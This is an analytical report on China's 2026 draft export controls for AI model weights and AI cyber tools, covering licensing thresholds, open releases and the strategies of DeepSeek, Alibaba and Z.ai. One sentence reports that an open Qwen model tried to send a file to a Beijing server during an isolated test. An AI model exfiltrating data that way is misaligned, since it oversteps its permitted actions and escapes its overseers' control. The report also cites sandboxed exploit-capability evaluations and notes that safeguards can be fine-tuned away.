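American officials used the figure of 10²⁶ first. In 2023 an executive order from President Biden required developers to report on models above it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used it again in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. China's commerce ministry said it had drawn on international practice in writing its draft, so the match may be deliberate.

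The American rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, but it would not have covered published weights, as Cheung and Wang explain. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

The two governments would treat publishing a model's weights differently. Under the 2025 rule, an American company that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could have posted the weights on Hugging Face without a licence, although it would have needed one to send them privately to a customer abroad. Under the October draft, a Chinese company with the same model would need a licence in both cases, even if officials granted the one for the upload automatically. The Chinese exemption for public technology does not apply to an unpublished model, because it covers only what is already public.

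Because developers already have to apply for a licence, Chinese officials can approve applications automatically at first and later become slower or stricter. The American rule did not give US officials this power.

### Models that can find software flaws

The cyber entries are the hardest to interpret. In Xinhua's report of the ministry's explanation, the restricted entry is "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology" and the prohibited one is "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology". Neither phrase makes clear whether the entry covers only tools built for these tasks or any model that can perform them.

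General models can now do much of it. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the two entries alongside GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August. A US government testing centre found GLM-5.3 the strongest at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it evaluated, about four months behind the American frontier. When Anthropic tested whether it could carry out an attack on a piece of software from start to finish, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, from the line that had worried Chinese officials in the summer, succeeded in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos in 6%. Anthropic ran these tests in isolated environments, so they measure skill and not real attacks.

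The exemption for public technology should apply to GLM-5.3, because the model was public before the draft appeared, but would not apply to a successor with the same capabilities.

The ministry's stated reasons favour a broad reading of the entries. It said that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could do harm if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. Those risks would be much the same whether or not Z.ai had designed its model for hacking. Z.ai said that the model's cyber skills had improved faster than expected during post-training, the stage after the main training run. If the entries covered only models designed for hacking, they would miss skills that emerge in this way. Huang Li's proposal would cover them, because it is based on what someone could do with the weights.

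But a broad reading of the prohibited entry would cover any strong coding model, because all of them can write some malicious code, particularly once a user has fine-tuned away their safeguards. Chinese developers could then not export the weights of any of their best models, and the ministry's automatic licence for open releases would be useless for them. The separate thresholds for large models would also serve little purpose. The ministry also said that most AI technology would remain free to export. The cyber entries therefore seem more likely to cover specialised tools, such as a program that automatically searches software for flaws or a model that a company has fine-tuned to write malware.

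The ministry's wording weakly supports this view. Its spokesperson described the prohibited technology as AI-driven in one answer and as "autonomously" driven by AI in another. The second description might cover only systems that produce and alter malware without a person directing them.

Even on a narrow reading, the two entries would be difficult to separate. Security researchers often write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is real and needs fixing. A criminal could use the same code to break in. The developer of a tool that writes exploits could apply for a licence if officials counted the tool as vulnerability discovery, but could not export it at all if they counted it as malicious code generation.

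The ministries could settle much of this in the final text by limiting the cyber entries to technology "specially designed" for the task, a common phrase in export-control lists. They used similar wording for agents in sensitive state work. If they leave it out of the cyber entries, a developer whose general model turns out to be good at hacking will have to ask the ministry before publishing the weights, or risk deciding for itself.

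## How the draft treats open releases and online services

The commerce ministry intends to treat a model that meets one of the draft's tests very differently depending on how it reaches users abroad. Foreigners could use the model through an app or an API without anyone applying for a licence. The developer would need a licence to publish the weights, but officials promise to grant it almost as soon as the developer applies. The developer would face the full two-stage review mainly if it gave unpublished weights to a foreign customer. The ministry explained most of these distinctions in its answers to the press on 16 October.

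### Models that are already public

Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar routes. "Public domain" here seems to mean only that anyone can obtain the technology. In copyright law, the term means that nobody owns the work, but the developers of most open-weight models keep their rights and license the models to the public.

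Rong considers whether the exemption would cover four large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it ranks in the global top ten, so it would also need a licence if it were new. DeepSeek has released the complete weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. Rong concludes that the new rules would not materially restrict this model or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 would not be exempt, because Baidu has kept it closed.

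"Already" in the exemption could mean that a model was public before the revised Catalogue took effect, or only that it is public at the time of export. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a large model in 2027, and Alibaba's cloud business then wants to install it for a customer in Dubai. Under the narrower reading, Alibaba might need a licence to deliver files that the customer could download from Hugging Face. Under the broader reading, it would not need one. The broader reading makes more sense, since requiring a licence for freely available files would protect very little. That reading would also mean that officials could control the weights of an open model only when the developer first publishes them.

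The exemption covers only what the developer has published. DeepSeek releases weights and detailed papers, but not its training data or everything its engineers know about training. If those engineers taught a company in Jakarta how to build a similar model, they could be exporting restricted technology even though DeepSeek's weights are public.

It is also unclear whether leaked weights would count as public. The announcement's list of ways a model can enter the public domain is open-ended, so a Chinese company could argue that stolen weights circulating online had become public and that it was free to export them. Officials would surely pursue whoever leaked the files, but they would have little to gain from controlling further copies.

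### New open releases

The developer of a new model above a threshold would need a licence to publish its weights. However, the ministry promises automatic licences for open releases, which it says would "basically" let companies export as soon as they file, compared with about nine weeks under the ordinary procedure.

The ministry's list of eased exports also includes Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, chip manufacturing at foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Several of these would help companies cope with China's chip shortage, so the list seems to reflect what the industry asked for more than how risky each export is.

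This fits the remarks of Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at Beijing Dacheng Law Offices who took part in the consultations before the draft. They said that the control points for some AI entries changed after the first version and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) takes their remarks from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in making the process look cooperative, but the lawyers' claim is plausible because the list closely matches the companies' needs.

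An automatic licence would not help the developer of a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data, and it might not help every developer of a restricted model. The ministry does not define open source in its answers. The MIT and Apache licences would presumably qualify. It is less certain that officials would accept a licence that bars commercial use or requires large hosting companies to pay. But Chinese officials use the term "open source" loosely and may well include a model released under such a licence.

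### Online services and models on devices

Hosted access, in which the customer never receives the weights, would not count as an export of large-model technology. The ministry explicitly excludes API calls, apps, websites and software as a service (business software that customers use over the internet), even if the company uses a restricted model to provide them. It would likewise control certain technologies but not the goods that companies manufacture with them.

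Foreign competitors could still learn a good deal from such a service by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The draft would leave it to the developer to prevent this. The developer can forbid distillation in its terms of service and block accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of requests.

The exclusion refers to restricted large models, so it does not clearly cover prohibited ones. If a company in Beijing served foreigners with a model trained on core data, no weights would leave China, which suggests that nothing would be exported under the ministry's test. But the prohibited entry describes models that "provide services" after such training, so a cautious company would ask before offering the service. The exclusion also does not mention agents, though companies usually offer them as online services.

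The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on local devices, which is harder to reconcile with its test. If a Chinese carmaker exports cars with a small language model in the dashboard, the weights leave the country, and a skilled owner could copy them. The ministry may have reasoned that a model small enough for a car or a phone is rarely worth protecting, or that it is just part of a product. But it gives no size limit in its answers. A desktop computer with enough memory can run a model with well over a hundred billion parameters, so companies and officials could easily disagree about what is lightweight.

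### Weights on servers abroad

Many online services for foreigners run on servers outside China. A developer that wants fast responses in Europe, or has customers who insist on keeping their data there, copies the weights to European servers. If the model is restricted, the ministry counts this as an export because the weights have left China.

The developer could still get an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud or worked under similar conditions where officials considered the risk "relatively controllable". The ministry says automatic licences "apply" to open releases but only "can apply" to these deployments, which suggests that officials would look at the circumstances.

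The condition favours large companies. Alibaba could put its models in its own foreign data centres fairly easily. A start-up that rents machines from Amazon in Frankfurt does not have its own cloud in any ordinary sense, and would have to persuade officials that it controlled the weights well enough. It might have an easier case if it rented from Alibaba's data centre in Singapore, because a Chinese company would control the machines.

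The draft is strictest when a foreign customer wants an unpublished restricted model on its own servers. If a bank in Frankfurt asked Baidu for a copy of ERNIE 5.0, Baidu would need an ordinary licence. Officials could spend nine weeks examining that transfer to a single known customer, yet let a developer release equally powerful weights to the whole world almost as soon as it files. This difference makes more sense if the ministry mainly worries that foreign companies will acquire exclusive Chinese technology, as Meta tried to do with Manus, because an open release gives no foreign company an advantage over Chinese ones.

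A developer could also avoid the ordinary review by publishing the weights first. The bank could then download them, and the developer could help install them without exporting restricted technology, as long as it added nothing unpublished. Rong seems to read the draft this way, since the article describes the controlled activity as substantial local deployment of restricted models that are not public.

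### The registration duty

Companies do not yet need licences for the technologies in the draft, but they must register exports of them. This duty took effect when the ministry published the announcement on 16 October and lasts until the revised Catalogue takes effect. A company must file on the ministry's website before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become the technology's owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics, said the duty applied even to exports already under way, China Money Network reports.

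The form covers the exporter and the intended use as well as the recipient, destination and value. A company can combine several technologies in one filing if they all go to the same recipient at once, but otherwise it should normally file separately. At least one company says it has registered an open release, so officials must have accepted a general answer about the recipient, perhaps the public or the site that would host the files.

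A company that registers is not asking for permission, as it would be with a licence. The announcement sets no grounds for rejecting a filing and no deadline for a decision. The ministry said it wanted to learn how much demand there was for exporting these technologies and to guard against potential risks. The filings should also give it a fairly good picture of which models developers plan to release, which would help it judge the effect of its thresholds before making them final.

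The duty covers all 40 listed technologies, including the 14 that the ministries want to prohibit. Until the prohibition takes effect, a company could in principle register one of those 14 and export it. But registering would alert the ministry to the planned export, and officials could then impose a temporary control under the Export Control Law or informally pressure the company by phone.

Some transfers that will later need a licence may escape registration for now. For example, a developer that copies weights to its own servers in Singapore keeps ownership of the technology and, if it has no separate company there, licenses it to nobody. It could therefore argue that none of the three named triggers applies, although the ministry could close this gap with a notice.

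### Paid licences and free uploads

Licensing Chinese technology for use abroad triggers the registration rules whether or not the foreign user pays. A hosting company in Chicago receives permission from a Chinese developer whether it pays for a model or downloads it under the MIT licence.

The final Catalogue could treat open-sourcing and private licensing differently, because the promise of an automatic licence for AI exports covers open-sourcing and does not mention private licensing. The omission looks deliberate, since the same announcement offers automatic licences to companies that license some biomedical technologies to foreigners without giving up ownership. But the ministry's list of AI exports is open-ended, so it could still add private licensing.

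If the Chicago company paid a developer for the weights of a restricted model that nobody else could get, the developer would need a full licence, because this would be an ordinary export of restricted technology. If the developer instead published the weights for everyone and charged the company only for the right to use them commercially, the weights would already be public when the contract was signed. The contract would give legal permission without transferring any technology, so by the ministry's test the payment should not require a licence.

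Hosting companies like to have a popular model running on the day of its release, which is easier if they get the weights a week or two early. The model is not yet public then, so an automatic licence for the later upload might not cover the early copy. A developer that wanted to be safe would give hosting companies the files at the same time as everyone else.

The first registrations suggest that companies distinguish between the two kinds of permission. Token Runner reports that MiniMax's stock-exchange statement lists overseas licensing alongside open release. MiniMax would have had less reason to mention licensing separately if it had thought an open release covered every use abroad.

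### Registrations and releases since October

Late on 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". It did not say which models they had registered. MiniMax confirmed the claim about itself the next day in a statement to the Hong Kong exchange. The claim about DeepSeek is less well supported because it comes only from Yuyuan Tantian. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

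The account's wording also fits poorly with the announcement. A company that only has to file a form does not "obtain" a right by filing it, yet some reports called the registrations an approval. The wording may be an exaggeration meant to make the government look generous. Or officials may check each filing and tell the company when it can go ahead, in which case registration already works somewhat like a licence. The announcement does not provide for such a step, but few developers would publish a large model while officials were still asking questions about it.

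The process was quick in either case. The ministry published the announcement on a Friday afternoon, so the two companies had at most four full working days to register before the post appeared. But both were prominent developers that the government had an interest in showing off, so a small company might wait longer.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, before the registration duty began, so the release is not evidence of how registration works. An EconoTimes headline on 22 October could give the impression that the weights were published under the new rules. MiniMax's filing is better evidence, because it concerns open releases that the company registered after 16 October. It shows that a developer could complete the paperwork for publishing weights, but not that the model was above one of the thresholds.

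The ministries had not issued a final Catalogue by 2 November, when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The comment period ended on 15 November, and the announcement gives no date for the final version. The ministries took a year to finalize their December 2022 draft. If they took as long this time, companies would be registering until the autumn of 2027.

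### Whether the draft favours open models

Some early reactions treated the draft as a threat to Chinese AI abroad. Rong's headline calls it an "AI ban", although the article explains that ordinary users and the large open models already online would be largely unaffected. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) mentions concerns that Beijing would make it harder for companies to take their models overseas just as foreign developers were turning to them as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

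The pessimists have a reasonable argument that the draft would discourage open releases. Developers of China's largest models would need a licence to publish their weights, but not to offer the same models through an API. A company already unsure whether to give away an expensive model would have one more reason to keep it closed. It would also have to plan for officials possibly changing their minds between the start of training and the release, which can be many months apart for a large model.

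Chinese state media present the draft as support for openness. Yuyuan Tantian told AI companies that they could carry on as usual, and contrasted the rules with the American framework of January 2025. Analysts and industry experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. That is true of even a strict licensing system, so it does not show that this one will be lenient. The promise of automatic licences and the exemption for public models are better evidence of leniency.

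The two sides are partly comparing open release with different alternatives. The draft favours openness for a developer that wants foreign customers to run its model on their own servers, because publishing the weights would be much easier than delivering them privately. A developer content to sell access through its own servers in China needs no licence, and publishing would only add paperwork. The draft therefore burdens private sales of weights most, and its effect on open models depends on how many developers see an API as a good substitute.

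The draft is also milder than the July reports suggested. The ministry left online services open, as in the plan the Financial Times described, but it promised to license open releases automatically instead of limiting downloads. It may have softened the plan after hearing from companies, as the two lawyers' account suggests, or the newspaper's sources may have described only one of several options. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that the rules could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of technology transfers.

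That seems about right for the near future. If officials grant the licences as promised, the developer of a large open release will have to fill in a form and perhaps wait a few days. The long-term effect depends on how binding the promise is.

### How an automatic licence could become a refusal

Chinese officials have traditionally used automatic licences to monitor trade. Before its 2026 revision, the Foreign Trade Law let the ministry require them for certain goods that anyone was free to import or export, and officials had to grant one to any trader who applied before clearing customs. For restricted technology, by contrast, officials may refuse a licence. The ministry now proposes automatic licences for technology that it also wants to restrict, but it has not explained what would happen if officials objected to a particular release.

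Officials would more likely keep their power to refuse than apply the traditional rule, which would entitle any developer that filled in the form correctly to publish. The ministry put the models in the restricted class, where it can refuse permission. If it had wanted only to know about large open releases, it could have left them under the existing system for technology outside the Catalogue, which already requires exporters to register their contracts, and adapted the form.

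The ministry could therefore end automatic approval without changing the law or the thresholds. It could leave open-sourcing out of the final list of eased exports, or remove it later. A smaller change would be to keep the automatic licence but add a condition, such as requiring the developer to first pass a test of the model's ability to find software flaws. Developers would still use the same website and perhaps the same form, but officials would take longer to answer and would sometimes refuse.

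Officials could also slow down a release without changing the rules. A developer planning an open release can't precisely answer the form's questions about recipients and destinations, so an official who wanted to delay the release could return the form as incomplete. China's Administrative Licensing Law requires officials who refuse a licence to give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. If they only ask for more information, the developer has no refusal to appeal.

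The ministry has promised extra support for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025. But a developer can't publish weights for those countries alone, because anyone who gets the files can pass them on. If Beijing wanted to give members better access than other countries, it would have to hold back some open releases and supply those models through private transfers or online services.

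The public promise restrains the ministry to some extent. Officials have told developers, investors and foreign governments that China supports open AI, and a formal refusal would make that claim harder to believe. A delay would attract less attention. But a leading model may be ahead of its rivals for only a few months, so if the ordinary nine-week review replaced the automatic licence, foreign users could lose much of the model's benefit even if officials approved its release.

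## What controls would mean for DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM

In early December 2026, DeepSeek was the only one of the three developers that let foreigners download its newest flagship. Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the weights, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.4 a week later. The timing of both launches, about a month after the October draft, suggests government pressure, but Alibaba was already keeping its best models closed in 2025, apparently for commercial reasons. The three companies use open weights for different purposes, so a ban on open releases would hurt some of them much more than others.

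### The flagships and the draft's tests

A new model would need a licence if it met any one of the draft's tests for size, training compute and global rank. The latest large models would fare as follows, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for comparison and a dash for each missing figure:

| Model | Weights | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training operations | Licence needed if new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
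| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | About 10²⁵ | Yes, because of its rank |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | Almost certainly below 10²⁶ | Probably, because of its rank |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Open | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Probably below 10²⁶ | Yes, because of its size |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | 2.4 trillion | – | – | Yes, because of its size |
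| GLM-5.3 | Open | Below 2 trillion | – | Probably below 10²⁶ | Only if it ranks in the top ten |
| GLM-5.4 | Closed | – | – | – | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 2.8 trillion | – | – | Yes, because of its size |

Kimi K3 most clearly exceeds the size threshold. The exemption for public technology would cover Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba has never published that model's weights.

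The compute test probably covers none of the open models whose active parameters are known. LabIndex, an online index of AI models, gives 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro. The usual rule of thumb (6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens) puts its training at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the threshold. Qwen3.8-Max, with 95 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold only after about 175 trillion tokens, nearly five times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3 in 2025. V4.1 Flash would need more than 1,000 trillion, even at the higher of its two active-parameter counts. Reinforcement learning after the main training run adds to these totals, but it would have to raise V4-Pro's about tenfold to reach the threshold.

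The memory GLM-5.3 needs gives a rough upper limit on its size. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes. A model with 2 trillion parameters would fit in that space only if each parameter used less than one bit, so GLM-5.3 is almost certainly smaller. Z.ai's GLM-5, from February, had 744 billion parameters and would fit at a little over two bits each, which is severe but workable compression.

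DeepSeek (2026) says V4.1 Flash outperforms V4-Pro with about a third of the parameters. If V4-Pro is in the top ten, as Rong reported, the smaller model probably is too, so DeepSeek could not escape the draft by shrinking its models unless it also made them worse. DeepSeek's claim needs some caution, because Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, says early outside evidence supported the model's value for money more than a clear lead in intelligence.

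Qwen4-Max's ranking depends heavily on the test. In Alibaba's own charts, it scored 75.7 on one coding benchmark, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Whatever its ranking, Alibaba would need a licence to export it because of its size.

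GLM-5.4 is the hardest to classify. Z.ai had not published the model's parameter count or benchmark results at launch, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). A member of the company's operations team said the company had been scaling up both the model and its "Loop Transformer" approach. A looped model generally sends each token through the same layers several times, so it does more computation with each parameter. The rule of thumb therefore has to count every pass, and the parameter count is an even poorer guide to ability. A developer could use this design to build a stronger model while staying under 2 trillion parameters.

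### DeepSeek

DeepSeek distributes its V4 models mainly through public repositories and its own API, according to its model card. V4 came out in late April and was the company's first model with more than a trillion parameters (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Its successor, V4.1 Flash, is on DeepSeek's Hugging Face page under the MIT licence. American companies also host DeepSeek's models. Nvidia, for example, offers V4-Pro as a trial service (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*).

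DeepSeek charges very little for its own API. In off-peak hours, V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.003 per million tokens of input that the system has recently processed and stored, and $0.60 per million tokens of output. Peak prices are double.

By a rough calculation, DeepSeek would earn at most a few million dollars a week on OpenRouter from V4.1 Flash, the marketplace's most popular model. The model handled about 41 trillion tokens there in one week of October. If 80% of them were stored input, 15% new input and 5% output, which is a guess at the mix for software agents, the traffic would be worth about $2.3 million at DeepSeek's off-peak prices and $4.5 million at its peak prices. This only indicates the scale, because some of that money went to other hosts and DeepSeek also has customers outside OpenRouter.

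DeepSeek benefits from publishing its weights in other ways. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed Chinese start-ups how open releases attract investment and talent. Webster adds that a start-up short of chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Outside hosts ease this problem by using their own chips to serve customers.

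DeepSeek's behaviour supports this explanation. It charges double at busy times to spread out demand, which a company with plenty of spare servers would have less reason to do. In the Chinese version of its September announcement, DeepSeek (2026) said it would try various ways to get the model deployed more widely, and invited anyone with about 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch. Few companies that depend on selling access to a model would help others set up a rival service.

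If Beijing stopped open releases, DeepSeek could keep selling API access to foreigners, but it would have to serve them all itself, and might have to raise prices or turn some away. It would lose customers whose policies forbid sending data to a Chinese company. Without open releases, it would also lose the main thing that distinguishes it from better-funded rivals.

Foreign users would also lose some protection if DeepSeek withdrew a model. Since 14 September, DeepSeek has sent all API requests for V4-Pro to V4.1 Flash, and it plans to continue until V4.1-Pro is ready. A business whose software depends on V4-Pro can still use it through Nvidia or run its own copy. If V4-Pro had been closed, the business would have had to accept the replacement.

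V4.1-Pro will be a better test of the draft than anything DeepSeek has released so far. In the V4 family, the Pro model had 5.6 times as many parameters as the Flash. If DeepSeek kept that ratio, V4.1-Pro would have about 3.1 trillion parameters, far above the size threshold. The company may choose a smaller model, but the September announcement describes the new architecture as designed to scale up. Even with half as many parameters, V4.1-Pro would probably rank high enough to need a licence. DeepSeek's reported registration in October suggests that officials may let it publish.

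### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba has published hundreds of Qwen models. It launched its top line, Max, in January 2025 but did not publish the weights of any Max model until August 2026. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Alibaba offered every Max model up to Qwen3.7-Max only through its API and chat app, while releasing the weights of smaller models.

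Cheung and Wang report that Chinese media described a dispute over this policy inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers put more emphasis on API revenue. The managers seem to have prevailed. Alibaba made the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model available only through its API, and in April it said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" while reserving the most capable ones for paying customers, according to AI Central, a newsletter.

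Webster thinks Alibaba most likely made the Qwen 3.6 decision for business reasons. Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba is a huge cloud provider. It has more capacity to serve users, and a customer who comes for the model may also buy storage, databases and computing power. AI Central describes how the small open models help bring in cloud customers. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run Qwen on their own machines also need cloud computing once they launch a product.

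Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Most of those derivatives must come from the smaller models, since Alibaba published no Max weights before August.

Alibaba had kept its best models closed while Moonshot and Z.ai traded the lead among open models. Within days of Kimi K3's launch in July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, and in August it released the weights. Webster describes this as a return to open Max models, but Qwen says on its GitHub page that it was the first open release of a Max-class model. The timing suggests that Alibaba did not want a start-up to have the best open model, though it may have planned the release earlier.

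Alibaba released the small Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache licence but released the Max model's weights under a licence of its own. Reports cited by eWeek say that a company with total revenue above $50 million in any 12 consecutive months needs a separate licence to sell access to the Max model or use it to run an AI work assistant. Webster says that Alibaba was following Moonshot in seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue.

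Under the revenue test, a hosting start-up with sales of $10 million could serve Qwen3.8-Max worldwide without paying, while a cloud company with sales of $10 billion would need Alibaba's agreement even if only a handful of its customers used the model. But few companies small enough to be exempt can afford to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) calls the licence a "platform play", which seems fair, because the licence charges the businesses that compete most directly with Alibaba's cloud.

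Such a licence is meant to solve a problem that DeepSeek accepts. When anyone may host a model for free, hosts compete until the price falls close to the cost of running it, which is good for customers but bad for a developer that has to recover the cost of training. A share of hosts' revenue lets the developer recover some of that cost, if the hosts pay. Whether foreign hosts would have to honour these terms is a separate legal question.

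In November, Alibaba again released its top model, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. Developers can use it through Alibaba's API for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The output price is 7.5 times DeepSeek's off-peak rate for V4.1 Flash, and no outside host can undercut it because the weights are closed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised to release smaller versions soon. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it published one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, designed for local use.

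The government may have influenced the decision on Qwen4-Max. The model is above the size threshold, and Alibaba was among the companies officials met in the summer. Safety may also have been a factor. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says that Alibaba strengthened the new model's safeguards after a series of incidents raised concern about the cyber risks of open models.

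The commercial explanation still seems the strongest. Alibaba had already kept its large models closed and its small ones open for most of the previous two years, before any draft existed. Qwen3.8-Max looks like the exception to that policy. Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared, and people could download its weights by early December, so officials were evidently not blocking every strong open model.

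A ban that covered only the largest open releases would hurt Alibaba less than its rivals, because Alibaba could keep selling Qwen4-Max through its API and publishing most of its small models. A ban on open releases of every size would hurt it much more, because developers would gradually stop building on Qwen and fewer of them would become Alibaba cloud customers.

### Z.ai

Z.ai moved in the opposite direction, from closed models to open ones, and may now be moving back. Li Zixuan, its director of product, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that the company's flagship model was still closed in 2024. The success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds by showing that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its API and other deals. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li said in the interview, which Cheung and Wang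 quote.

Li also said that without open weights Z.ai would not get into the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". This problem particularly affects Chinese companies, and open weights get around it by letting American customers use GLM through an American host. Z.ai's trade blacklisting in 2025 probably made some customers even more wary of dealing with it directly.

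Z.ai earns money from an API and from the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers. In June 2026 the plan cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium tiers, according to *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026). Z.ai's shares in Hong Kong jumped after it made GLM-5.2 open source, but this may not show that investors reward openness. Anthropic had suspended access to Fable and Mythos worldwide only a few days earlier, and investors may have been betting that customers who had lost access would switch to Chinese models, open or closed.

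Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August but held back the weights to strengthen the safeguards on the model's cyber skills first. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitGym, which tests the use of flaws in attacks, it scored 105 with a two-hour limit, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, after Z.ai had missed its own deadline.

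A company can evidently delay an open release for safety reasons even if no law requires it. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, as the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face shows, while *GLM-5.3-Flash* has the MIT licence. Alibaba had split its August releases in the same way.

An official delay could be much longer than Z.ai's two weeks. The government's ordinary review takes nine weeks, and GLM-5.4 replaced GLM-5.3 after about 14. If a model like GLM-5.3 went through that review, foreigners would receive the weights only about five weeks before the next flagship came out. By then, some of the American companies Li wanted to reach would have chosen another model.

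GLM-5.4 complicates Li's argument because Z.ai launched it with closed weights and offered it first to Coding Plan subscribers, according to Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026). The company may publish the weights later, as it did with GLM-5.3. But Li was speaking a year earlier, when fewer foreigners had heard of GLM. Z.ai may have decided that enough foreigners now trust its service to pay for it directly, and so begun to take its share of the market.

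A permanent ban would probably still hurt Z.ai more than Alibaba. Z.ai has no comparable cloud business to fall back on, and programmers who buy cheap subscriptions are easier to win as customers than large American companies with strict data rules. If Li was right about those companies, Z.ai would lose most of them, including some that pay nothing today but might have bought support or other services later.

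### ByteDance's closed Doubao

Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. It has published the weights of some others, however. ByteDance owns some of the world's most popular apps, so it can reach a large audience with its models without outside hosts. It is also already well known, so it has less to gain from the kind of fame that open releases brought DeepSeek and Z.ai.

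A ban on open releases would barely affect Doubao's business. It might help ByteDance a little, because Chinese businesses that now run free copies of DeepSeek's models would have to pay someone for access to the next ones. ByteDance therefore has little commercial reason to oppose a ban, and Alibaba has less reason than it did in August. If officials listen mainly to the largest companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot could end up arguing for open releases with little support from the rest of the industry.

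## What can be controlled after weights are published

In the eleven days between the launch of Kimi K3 and the upload of its weights on 27 July 2026, Moonshot AI controlled the model as completely as OpenAI controls ChatGPT. Demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Until the upload, Beijing could have ended all foreign use with a single order to Moonshot. Once the weights were on Hugging Face, the same order would have cut off only the customers of Moonshot's own service.

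### How copies spread

The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted. They would take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, and they fit on a two-terabyte drive. Far more people can therefore store and share a copy than have the chips to run the model.

Copies of published weights are stored in other Hugging Face accounts and on hosting companies' private servers. Users can also share the files over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders send pieces to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. For each large file, Hugging Face publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who has saved the checksums can confirm that a copy from an unknown source is genuine, even after the original is no longer available.

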